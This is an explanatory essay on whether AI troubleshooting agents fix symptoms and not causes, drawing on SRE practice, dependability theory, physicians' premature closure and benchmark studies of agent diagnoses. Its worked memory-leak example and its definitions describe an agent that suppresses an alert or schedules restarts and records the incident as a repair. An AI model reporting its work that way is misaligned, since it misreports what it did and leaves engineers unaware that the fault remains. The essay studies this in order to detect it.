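# Do AI troubleshooting agents fix symptoms instead of causes, and how would we detect it?

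## Symptoms, faults and the ways an incident can be closed

A troubleshooting agent is an AI system that investigates a failure and then proposes or carries out a fix. It uses a large language model to choose each step, and tools to search records, run commands and edit files. Companies use such agents in two settings. In code repair, an agent receives a bug report, looks for the defect in the source code, edits the code and runs the tests. In operations, an agent works on a live service, such as a website that has slowed down or stopped responding, and has to find out why and get it working again. Engineers call the job of keeping such services running site reliability engineering, or SRE.

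In both settings, an agent can produce a symptom fix, meaning that it removes the symptom but leaves the fault in place and presents the result as a repair. A symptom is a visible effect, such as a crash, slow responses or a warning on a screen. A fault is the defect that starts the failure, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a failing disk. After a symptom fix, the ticket closes, but the failure can return days later and look like a new incident.

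The two settings now overlap. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, notes in *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already investigate a Kubernetes cluster. (Kubernetes is software that starts, stops and replaces a service's programs across many machines.) Operations agents now write code. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the company Cognition that handles thousands of production alerts a day. At one customer it often fixes medium-severity problems itself, or opens and tests a code change before it pages an engineer. The number of alerts explains part of the demand for such agents. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that some customers of the vendor NeuBird were getting millions of alerts a day when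 they signed on.

Suppose a service uses 500 MB of memory when it starts, and a bug makes it hold on to another 50 MB every hour, which programmers call a memory leak. The process crashes when it reaches 2,000 MB, after 30 hours. Kubernetes then restarts it at 500 MB, and the leak continues, so it crashes every 30 hours. The team has also set an alert, an automatic warning that fires when memory use passes 1,800 MB. This happens after 26 hours, four hours before the crash.

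### From alert to closure

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, describes troubleshooting as repeated guessing and testing. Engineers start from a report that something is wrong, look at measurements and logs, and list possible causes. They test each cause by comparing it with what the system is doing, or by changing the system in a controlled way and watching the result. An agent follows much the same process in six steps: alert, evidence, hypothesis, action, check and closure.

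In the leaking service, the alert fires at hour 26 and the agent starts gathering evidence. It has logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use) and traces (the path of one request through all the programs that handle it). *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, reports that logs alone are seldom enough. Engineers also consult past incidents, written procedures and configuration, and the most informative log lines are often rare ones among many routine messages. Agents therefore mostly read at first. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live test systems and counted about 19 to 28 read commands before the first attempt at a fix.

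Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a case from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling halfway. Within 14 minutes the agent had put a diagnosis on the ticket, with evidence and a recommended next step. The diagnosis left open whether the problem came from a production bug or a change in capacity, and a human engineer decided what to do.

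Rising memory use can also have several explanations. The program may leak memory, traffic may have grown, someone may have enlarged a cache, or the limit may be too low. Choosing among these requires distinguishing a cause from something that happened to change at the same time. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, rates the model as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still weak at making this distinction. Research on physicians describes two related errors. Premature closure is ending the search for a diagnosis before considering the available evidence. Anchoring is holding to an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it. Debiasing is any training, procedure or instruction meant to reduce such systematic errors.

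The action may be a restart, a rollback to an earlier version, a new setting or an edit to the code. Restarts are common. In SREGym, the command that restarts a service accounted for 29 to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made. The oracle is whatever then determines whether the fix counts as successful. In code repair, the oracle is usually a set of automatic tests, and a code change that passes all of them is called a plausible patch, whether or not it removes the fault. In operations, the oracle may be only the alert itself, and the agent or the engineer closes the ticket because the alert has stopped.

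Clark and colleagues count a run as a full success only if the agent names the right fault and their oracle then finds the fault gone and the system healthy. The best agent they tested did this in 61% of runs, and Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin Oncall reached 100% in October 2026. An agent can thus find and remove a fault that researchers have planted and written a check for, but in an ordinary incident nobody has planted the fault or written a check for it.

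### Fault, error, failure

The terms for what happens inside the system come from dependability research. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes a causal chain of faults, errors and failures. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one takes judgement. A fault can lie dormant for a long time and becomes active when it produces an error. Many errors never affect the service users receive.

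In the leaking service, the fault is a missing instruction to release memory. It lies dormant until a request runs through that part of the program. The error is the memory that the process then holds but no longer needs, which grows for 30 hours before any user notices. The failure is the crash. Both the error and the failure can produce symptoms. The growing memory triggers the alert, and users complain about the crash.

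The chain continues, because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. If an online shop's checkout page calls the leaking service, the service's crash is a fault from the checkout team's point of view. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of the SRE handbook, gives the example of slow database reads, which are a symptom to the engineers who run the database and a cause to the engineers whose website waits for it. An agent's diagnosis therefore depends heavily on which components it can access. An agent that can see only the checkout page might add a retry and report an unavailable dependency as the cause, which would be correct given what it could see.

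Clark and colleagues use the same chain to build their test cases, and they plant faults rather than symptoms. A tool that just kills programs or drops network packets produces convincing symptoms but no fault to repair, so the only remedy is to switch the tool off.

### Repair, mitigation, symptom fix, suppression

An incident can close in four ways. A repair removes the fault. A mitigation limits the harm while the fault may remain, and whoever applies it declares it as temporary, so that a record of the unfinished work survives. An undeclared symptom fix may consist of exactly the same commands as a mitigation, but it goes on record as a repair. Alert suppression is a symptom fix that changes only the reporting: someone silences the alert or raises its limit, and the service runs on as before. (Some benchmarks use "mitigation" more strictly. In SREGym a mitigation succeeds only if the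 fault itself is resolved, which makes it a repair in these terms.)

Restoring service before looking for the cause is standard practice. In a major outage, Google tells engineers to resist the instinct to look for the root cause immediately, because users aren't helped if the system fails while engineers investigate. Engineers should first get the system working as well as it can, by diverting traffic or switching off subsystems, and save logs and other evidence for later. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar order for bugs, where a workaround may isolate the fault before maintainers remove it. Planned restarts are also an established practice, called software rejuvenation, which clears the effects of software ageing before they lead to failure. An agent that restarts the leaking service at hour 26 has done nothing wrong, although ideally it would save a copy of the memory first,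 since the restart destroys the best evidence of what was leaking.

Turning alerts off can also be honest, as long as it isn't presented as the repair. The Google team that ran Bigtable, a large storage system, once received so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. According to Google, the team temporarily lowered its performance target and disabled email alerts, then used the time this freed to fix longer-term problems in Bigtable and the storage layers beneath it.

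In Gmail's early days, bugs in its task scheduler proved difficult to remove, so the team built a tool that nudged the scheduler to limit the harm to users. Some engineers wanted to automate the whole loop until they had a better solution. Others feared that this would delay the real fix, and the chapter calls the fear credible because teams forget a workaround or put off the proper fix indefinitely. A declared mitigation can therefore become a symptom fix without anyone making a false statement. Agents probably make this problem worse, because someone woken every night by the same alert has a reason to press for a repair, and an agent that answers the alert removes that reason.

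### One leak, four changes

Suppose the agent acts on the leaking service just after a crash, when the process is back at 500 MB. It can raise the alert limit to 2,200 MB, so the alert will never fire again because the process crashes at 2,000 MB. It can also schedule a restart every 24 hours, raise the memory limit from 2,000 to 4,000 MB, or find the missing instruction and fix the leak. The time to the next crash is the memory limit minus the starting level, divided by the rate of the leak.

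| Change | Memory after 1 hour | Next crash at 50 MB an hour | Next crash at 100 MB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert limit | 550 MB | after 30 hours | after 15 hours |
| Restart daily | 550 MB | none | after 15 hours |
| Raise the memory limit to 4,000 MB | 550 MB | after 70 hours | after 35 hours |
| Fix the leak | 500 MB | none | none |

For the first hour, the four changes look alike. The alert is quiet, every request succeeds, and a 50 MB difference in memory use is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation in traffic. After 24 hours the alert is still quiet in all four cases, but the memory graph shows use climbing towards 1,700 MB in three of them and flat in the fourth. If the agent raised the alert limit, the process crashes without warning at hour 30. It lasts almost three days if the agent raised the memory limit instead.

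The daily restart is the difficult case. At the present leak rate, the process never exceeds 1,700 MB, which is below both the crash level and the original alert limit, so the service could look healthy for months to someone who watches only crashes and alerts. If traffic doubled and the leak doubled with it, the process would crash after 15 hours, nine hours before the next restart. A smaller increase could also cause a crash, because a restart every 24 hours works only while the process leaks less than 1,500 MB a day, or 62.5 MB an hour, which is just a quarter above the present rate. A loop that restarted the process at every alert would hide the leak for even longer.

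If the agent marks the ticket "resolved" each time, raising the alert limit is alert suppression, the daily restart and the larger memory limit are symptom fixes, and only the last change is a repair. If the agent had instead written "restarting daily until we find the leak" on the ticket, the restart would have been a mitigation, and the crash at hour 15 would not have been a surprise.

### Is there a root cause to find?

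The example has a single fault, but many people who study accidents think that serious failures look nothing like it and that searching for a root cause is a mistake. The physician Richard Cook makes the classic case in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems have many layers of defence and always contain several flaws, each too small to do much damage alone. An accident happens when several flaws combine, each necessary but only jointly sufficient. In Cook's view, calling one of them the root cause serves a social need to blame something specific and shows no technical understanding of the failure. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) brought the argument into software operations. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) goes further and argues that investigators should study interactions instead of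 causes.

SREGym contains a failure of this sort, in which Clark and colleagues configure a hotel booking application so that requests time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They load it with 3,000 requests a second and add a brief burst of processor work. The requests time out and retry together, and the retries keep the system overloaded, so it stays down after the burst ends. The retry setting, the load and the burst each contribute, so calling any one of them the cause would be arbitrary.

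The objection also has a practical side, which can be seen in hospitals that borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for selecting the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted a wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had selected it. Peerally and colleagues partly blame the word "root", which implies a single cause and encourages a simple story. They also find that investigators may stop at a cause that suits everyone and tend to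 settle for weak remedies such as reminders. They cite estimates that organisations carry out only 45 to 70% of the planned actions.

A fix reaches the cause if the failure does not recur when someone applies its trigger again. The root cause is then the fault, or set of faults, whose removal stops the failure from recurring under the same conditions. Google's definition is similar. It calls a root cause a defect whose repair "instills confidence that this event won't happen again in the same way", and allows several in one incident, each of which needs repair. This definition is weaker because it relies on confidence, which people can also get from a quiet alert, rather than on the result of applying the trigger again.

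By this definition, the hospital's poster and protocol did not address the cause, because the failure happened again when the trigger recurred in another lens operation. For the booking application, engineers don't need to decide which factor was the real cause. They can change the retry setting, apply the same load and the same burst, and see whether the system recovers. If it does, they have removed one necessary part of the combination, though there may be other parts worth removing.

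Another objection is that a cause may produce a failure only some of the time. Surfing Complexity's *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024) asks whether a configuration system that makes mistakes easy leads to an incident every time somebody uses it. Presumably it doesn't, so the post favours the term "contributors". Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the bugs left in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. For such bugs, a single trial without a failure proves little, so the definition has to compare how often the failure occurs over many trials before and after the fix.

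Cook also argues that the hidden flaws in a complex system change all the time, so an identical accident is very unlikely to happen again whatever anyone does, and the lack of a repeat doesn't show that the remedy worked. For an ordinary software failure, this is a good reason to apply the trigger on purpose instead of waiting to see whether the failure recurs. For a rare catastrophe that nobody can restage, the definition doesn't help, and Cook's scepticism still applies. But troubleshooting agents receive thousands of alerts each day, and these can hardly all be rare catastrophes.

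Whether a fix passes also depends on how the test triggers the fault. If the old traffic is replayed to the leaking service at its original speed, the daily restart passes because it always interrupts the rise in memory use before the service crashes. If the same 30 hours of requests arrive within 12 hours of a restart, the service crashes. With a memory limit of 4,000 MB, it survives the faster replay too, and crashes only once the requests have leaked 3,500 MB. The service without the leak keeps running however many requests arrive.

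## How physicians settle on a wrong diagnosis

Physicians also work by guessing and testing, and since the 1970s researchers have studied how some of them stop at a wrong guess. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, describe a patient who arrived at a Swiss hospital with a fever, a racing heart and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The physicians diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. A blood test then raised the possibility of a clot. Ultrasound showed no clot in the leg and no strain on the heart, but an iodine allergy ruled out the usual scan of the lungs, so the team gave blood thinners as a precaution. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight and they needed oxygen, the team suspected that a clot had reached the lungs. Over the next few hours the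 skin changed and the pain became disproportionately severe. In the morning surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys the tissue under the skin.

The patient did have a leg infection, so the first diagnosis was close to the truth, which probably made it harder to give up.

### From complaint to diagnosis

A physician who hears a complaint makes a short list of diseases that could explain it, called a differential diagnosis. To test one of them, the physician asks what else should be true if the patient has it. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) gives the example of a breathless patient who may have heart failure. Heart failure should raise the blood level of BNP, a hormone that an overloaded heart releases, and widen the large vein leading into the heart. If the physician finds neither sign,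 other explanations such as pneumonia deserve more attention.

Emergency physicians think of about a quarter of their hypotheses before they meet the patient and most of the rest in the first five minutes. These early guesses are often good. In one study from the 1980s, primary care physicians had the right diagnosis from the main complaint alone in 78% of cases.

Psychologists explain this speed by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Physicians think fast when they match a patient to remembered patterns, effortlessly and mostly unconsciously, and slowly when they deliberately weigh the findings one by one. According to Corrao and Argano, experts use fast thinking more than novices do and get much better results from it, because they have seen many more patients they can compare a new one with.

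Fast thinking relies on shortcuts that sometimes fail. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, adapted from a 2003 paper by the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, lists more than thirty ways a physician's thinking can go wrong. Five concern how the search for a diagnosis narrows or ends.

| Error | What the physician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Ends the search before considering the available evidence | Diagnoses migraine and never reads the blood result that points to an inflamed artery |
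| Anchoring | Holds to an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it | Decides that chest pain comes from a pulled muscle and keeps to this after an abnormal heart tracing |
| Availability bias | Overrates a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind | Diagnoses influenza in a patient with meningitis, after a week full of influenza cases |
| Confirmation bias | Looks for evidence that supports a diagnosis and neglects evidence against it | Suspects heart failure and asks about swollen ankles but not about fever |
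| Search satisficing | Stops looking once something turns up | Finds one fracture on an X-ray and misses a second |

In search satisficing, the first finding may be correct, and the harm comes from failing to look for others. The other errors are harder to tell apart. A reviewer of the swollen leg case could say that the team closed too early on erysipelas, or that it anchored on a clot although the ultrasound had shown no sign of one. These errors also tend to occur together. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with junior physicians, those who anchored were more likely to close prematurely and took longer to reach a diagnosis.

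### How often it happens

Most earlier counts of diagnostic error covered high-risk groups, such as patients who had died or gone to intensive care. Marx and colleagues studied ordinary medical patients. Two physicians reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022, looking for missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis. They found that 52 patients (15%) had at least one. The error harmed 43 of the 52, five of them severely. In 40 cases the treating physicians had considered the correct diagnosis late or never, and in 26 they had given too much weight to a competing one.

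Earlier studies, as Marx and colleagues summarise them, put the rate of diagnostic error at 5 to 23% of hospital inpatients and 5 to 13% of outpatients. The rate depends heavily on how researchers count errors. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used insurance data on about 303,000 emergency hospitalisations in the United States. They counted a possible error if an emergency department had sent the patient home in the nine days before, and found a rate of 3.2%. Estimates of the total harm vary even more. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error* estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled, while previous estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million.

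Reviewers often disagree about whether an error occurred, even when they have the full record. The two Swiss reviewers independently found an error in the same 18 patients. Most of the other errors came from cases they initially disagreed on and then settled through discussion, with senior colleagues where necessary.

### One hundred errors, judged afterwards

The usual evidence that physicians stop too early is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the physicians where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error.

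The researchers found no fault with anyone in seven of the 100 cases, as can happen when a disease presents unusually. In the other 93 they counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Organisational problems, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65 cases, and problems in the physician's thinking contributed to 74. Both must therefore have been present in 46 cases, leaving 28 with only a thinking problem and 19 with only an organisational one. So although people often cite this study as evidence about flawed reasoning, the typical error in it had several causes, much like the accidents Cook describes.

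Premature closure was the most common cause of the errors. Missing knowledge caused only around 3% of them, according to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2021). The paper also describes one of the cases, in which physicians gave too much weight to a high white blood cell count. They diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the patient had a bone marrow disease and the count had been stable.

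Graber and colleagues studied only errors, so their counts can't show whether physicians stop early more often when they are wrong. A physician who settles on migraine after two minutes and is right is not in the sample. If physicians stop just as early when they are right, early stopping will appear in most errors without having caused them.

Reviewers also know whether the diagnosis turned out to be right, and this affects how many biases they find. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians a list of biases to look for in eight written accounts of how a colleague had worked through a case. Half of the accounts ended by implying that the diagnosis had been right, and half that it had been wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, although the quality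 of the reasoning did not depend on the ending. They also couldn't agree on which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

This is a serious problem for any ranking of biases by frequency, including the finding that premature closure is the most common. Interviewing the physicians is of limited help, because people reason quickly and partly without awareness. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* gives this as a reason to track physicians' eye movements instead of asking them what they were thinking.

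### A distractor, early or late

An experiment avoids the problem of hindsight because the researchers decide beforehand which information is misleading. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues ran such an experiment with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates (*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, 2026). They believe their study is the first to measure premature closure directly. Earlier researchers had inferred it, for instance from incomplete lists of a patient's problems.

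Each student diagnosed 12 written cases, all based on real patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Each case had three versions. Two contained a distractor, a conspicuous finding that suggests a different disease, placed near the beginning in one and near the end in the other. The third had no distractor. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each.

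In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has pain in the upper abdomen. The lawyer drinks heavily and has spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest, a liver with an irregular surface and shrunken testicles. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. The history also mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and the researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error due to this distractor.

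The experiment was meant to decide between two explanations of how a distractor causes diagnostic errors. One is premature closure, in which the distractor makes students confident of a wrong diagnosis, so they pay less attention to the information that follows. The other is that the distractor adds a hypothesis that competes with the correct one, so students hesitate between them and sometimes choose the wrong one. Either could lead to more errors, but premature closure should make students read faster than they would without the distractor, while hesitation should make them read more slowly.

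| Distractor | Accuracy (1 = fully correct) | Share of errors due to the distractor | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Near the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| Near the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

(The third column gives the share of all answers that were errors of this kind. Without a distractor, some students still arrived at the same wrong disease.)

An early distractor reduced accuracy by about 60% and reading time by 11%, or from about 74 seconds to 65 for a case of 150 words. The time difference is small, but it fits premature closure, which implies faster reading, better than the account based on competing hypotheses, which implies slower reading. Reading time fell most on the physical examination screen, where students spent 16% less time per word. In the cirrhosis case, this screen described the blood vessels, the liver and the testicles,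 so students read faster through some of the best evidence for the right answer. The differences on the laboratory screen were not statistically significant.

When the distractor came late, reading time did not differ significantly from reading time without a distractor. That fits premature closure too, since a student who has read nearly the whole case has little left to skip. But students who saw the distractor late made almost as many errors due to it as students who saw it early, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly either. Hurried reading therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a distractor can evidently mislead students who have read the rest of the case at a normal pace.

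Al Essa and colleagues caution that their instructions may well have encouraged early closure, because they told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as fast as possible and bear in mind that first impressions are often correct. They add that faster reading could also come from confirmation bias, with students reading on only to check the diagnosis they already had. Another limitation is that the participants were students, who scored just 0.27 without any distractor. Physicians in training had shown similar drops in accuracy in earlier experiments with the same cases, but those experiments had not established that early distractors shorten reading.

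### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Croskerry and others blame most diagnostic errors on biases in fast thinking. The catalogue describes premature closure as a powerful tendency behind a high proportion of missed diagnoses, and quotes the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." On this view, physicians often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it, so they should learn to recognise situations where their intuition misleads them and slow down. Medical schools still teach this. The 2026 guide *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* attributes errors largely to biases rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

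There is evidence for this view. Researchers can deliberately induce some of these errors with distractors, and the simulation pilot found that junior physicians made them about as often late in their first year of practice as early in it. If missing knowledge were the main cause, the errors would probably have become less frequent over the year, though a pilot study could easily miss a modest improvement.

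Geoff Norman of McMaster University, who has studied clinical reasoning for decades, leads a group of researchers who disagree. They argue that errors arise in slow thinking as well. Premature closure happens while a physician is gathering and weighing evidence, which is slow thinking by most definitions. Taking more time doesn't reliably make a diagnosis more accurate either, as Staal, Alsma and colleagues also warn. Senior physicians generally make fewer errors than junior ones, as one would expect if errors came mainly from gaps in knowledge. Zwaan and colleagues found that experts can't agree on whether a bias is present in a case, so it is hard to see how a physician could spot one while treating a patient.

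In *The stories the data can tell* (2026), a commentary on the experiment with the students, Norman questions whether they were biased at all. The researchers know that the distractor is misleading, but to a student it is one more piece of clinical information. A rational reader who learns that a patient once had prostate cancer should think recurrent cancer more likely.

A student can answer "cancer" because of the distractor without making a mistake in reasoning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds between two diagnoses by the ratio of how often each disease produces the new finding. Suppose the rest of the case makes cirrhosis seem twice as likely as recurrent cancer to the student, and the distractor is three times as common with recurrent cancer as with cirrhosis. The distractor then shifts the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of cirrhosis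 to 3 to 2 in favour of recurrent cancer.

For a specialist who knows what spider-shaped blood vessels and an irregular liver mean, the rest of the case might favour cirrhosis by 40 to 1. The same distractor lowers those odds to 40 to 3, which leaves the specialist 93% sure of cirrhosis. Both physicians have updated by the same factor, but only the one who knew less reaches the wrong diagnosis.

Norman reports that an AI model set up to do this kind of calculation on the cirrhosis case behaved as expected. But the argument has a gap, which Norman partly concedes. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the distractor's position should make no difference to a Bayesian reader. Norman answers that the effect of position is small. This is fair for accuracy, but the experiment's main finding was faster reading after an early distractor, and Bayes' rule gives no reason for that. Norman's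 summary describes shorter reading as an effect of distractors in general, whereas Al Essa and colleagues found it only for early ones. Even the faster reading may have been sensible, since someone with a queue of patients has good reason to spend less time on a case that already looks clear, and the mistake would then lie in how clear the case looked.

Al Essa and colleagues largely agree with Norman about the cause, which is not very surprising, because two of them, Schmidt and Mamede, have written with him on the role of knowledge. They regard premature closure as a consequence of the confidence that physicians place in an early hypothesis, rather than as a bias in itself, which is the common view. They write that "the biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." They also report that their other experiments found no effects of bias in physicians who knew enough about the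 diseases in question, especially the findings that distinguish each disease from similar ones.

If they are right, Graber and colleagues' figure of 3% for missing knowledge is probably far too low. A reviewer who sees that a physician stopped too soon will record premature closure, and may never ask whether the physician knew of any finding that gave reason to continue. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also mentions that a lack of diagnostic skill, for example in reading scans, may cause premature closure.

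The two explanations can also hold for the same error. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* analysed how participants talked through clinical exam questions. It found signs of a bias in 59% of the questions and of a flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth showed signs of both. A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to errors to a similar degree. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, though it is hard to quantify either contribution when reviewers can't reliably identify a bias.

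The dispute matters most for what to do about errors. A warning to slow down and consider alternatives should help physicians who have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, and will do little for those who lack it. Cautioning the Swiss team against anchoring would have given it a reason to doubt that the patient had a clot, but no other diagnosis to consider. A reminder that blood-filled blisters on a swollen leg can be a sign of necrotising fasciitis would have given it something to check. Likewise, an instruction to keep looking should be of little use to any diagnostician, including one that looks for faults in software, that doesn't know which observation would distinguish the likely causes.

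## The same errors in the reasoning of AI agents

A troubleshooting agent that reads one log line and restarts the service seems to have stopped its search too early, like a physician who diagnoses migraine and never reads the blood result. Physicians call this error premature closure. Applied to an agent, the term may mean only that the agent stopped while relevant evidence was available and unread. It may also imply that the same circumstances, such as a misleading early finding, lead both agents and physicians to stop. Or it may imply that the same process causes both to stop, for instance confidence in an early guess that makes further evidence seem less worth reading.

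The description is easier to justify for agents than for physicians. Logs record every command an agent runs and every file it opens, so researchers can see what it left unread without relying on the agent's account of its reasoning. Testing the other two claims requires experiments in which researchers change the evidence and see whether the errors change too. Most studies of agents have instead labeled transcripts of what the agents did.

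### 48,000 diagnoses of cloud failures

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely downloadable language models in 48,000 diagnoses. The cases came from two test systems with about 150 planted faults each, such as a missing file, high memory use or lost network packets. For each case, the model received the alerts caused by the fault and information about which services call each other and which machines they run on. It had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault and a path by which the fault could have caused the alerts.

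The models worked in three ways. In one, a model received everything at once and answered directly. In another, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up. In the third, it wrote a plan first and revised it as results came in. None of the models could search raw logs, run code or change the system, because the researchers wanted to study the reasoning on its own.

The best model, a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%, respectively.

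To find out how the diagnoses went wrong, the researchers worked through 170 transcripts and drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures.

| Kind | Failures |
|---|---|
| Working through the task | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts; treating an imagined tool result as real; speculating instead of checking; repeating itself without progress; arithmetic mistakes |
| Knowledge of troubleshooting | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service when the evidence fits all copies; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
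| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; placing a cause after its effect; claiming a causal link without support; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |

They then had GPT-5 look for these failures in 3,073 transcripts, and it found about five in each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30, with nearly perfect agreement (0.92 out of 1).

The names don't quite match those used for physicians. GPT-5 was instructed to mark "anchoring" when an agent had considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, even if nothing contradicted its first idea, which is closer to premature closure. Anchoring in the medical sense appears on the list as "failure to update belief". In the example given to GPT-5, an agent blames Redis, a program that keeps data in memory, for discarding data, and still blames it after a tool reports that Redis is normal.

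For each failure, Riddell and colleagues compared how often agents answered correctly when they showed the failure and when they didn't. The risk difference is the first rate minus the second, and the relative risk is the first divided by the second. Suppose agents that anchor are right in 15% of cases and the others in 35%. The risk difference is then minus 20 percentage points, and the relative risk is 0.43, meaning that agents that anchor are right less than half as often. On a much harder system, the rates might be 1.5% and 3.5%, which would give the same relative risk but a risk difference of minus 2 points.

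Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 points in correctness and a relative risk below 0.55. This held whether the researchers scored the component, the type of fault or both.

These are associations, and they could arise even if anchoring never caused a wrong diagnosis. A difficult incident may leave an agent with only one hypothesis and make that hypothesis likely to be wrong. An agent may repeat itself because its investigation has already gone wrong. Weaker models may also anchor more and diagnose less accurately. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, anchored more than most and was rarely right.

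GPT-5 also seems to have known the correct answers. Its instructions describe the true cause as "context only" and forbid it to mark a failure just because the agent got the cause wrong. If the outcome still sways GPT-5, as it swayed the physicians in the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, hindsight bias explains part of the 15-point drop.

Weak evidence and blaming the component that reports a symptom were both associated with *better* answers, but this is an artefact of the task. Every agent had to supply three hypotheses, even if it had good grounds for only one. An agent could list the right cause first and then add two poor hypotheses. GPT-5 would mark the failure in the poor hypotheses, while the answer as a whole counted as correct.

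The models are also old and mostly small, since the researchers chose ones that a company could run on its own machines. The SREGym results show that agents built on newer models find planted faults far more often. The failure rates therefore probably don't apply to newer agents, though the same types of failure may well occur in them.

### Blaming the component that reports the symptom

Riddell and colleagues call one of the 16 failures "confused provenance". In their example, a web service logs an error that occurred in a service it depends on, and the agent names the web service as the root cause. An agent that acts on this diagnosis would treat a symptom. It might restart the web service or make it retry failed requests, which could stop the alert for a while, but the fault is in another component that the agent hasn't examined.

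Confused provenance is an easy mistake to make because the component that detects a problem often produces the clearest messages about it, while the faulty component may log nothing. The mistake was about equally common across models and ways of working, which the researchers take as a sign that the models lack knowledge specific to troubleshooting.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) found something similar in written diagnoses. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. After removing any sentences that gave away the cause, they asked language models to infer it from the title and a summary. They hand-checked three models' answers on 125 incidents. Of the 375 answers, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely.

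Engineers often explain an incident as "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B is the cause. The models' answers tended to repeat A, which the summary usually mentioned, and miss B. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers. The model's answer was that the file upload function had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database".

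This answer still scored well on automatic text-similarity measures because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the engineers' explanation. A benchmark that relies on these measures therefore gives credit for restating the symptom.

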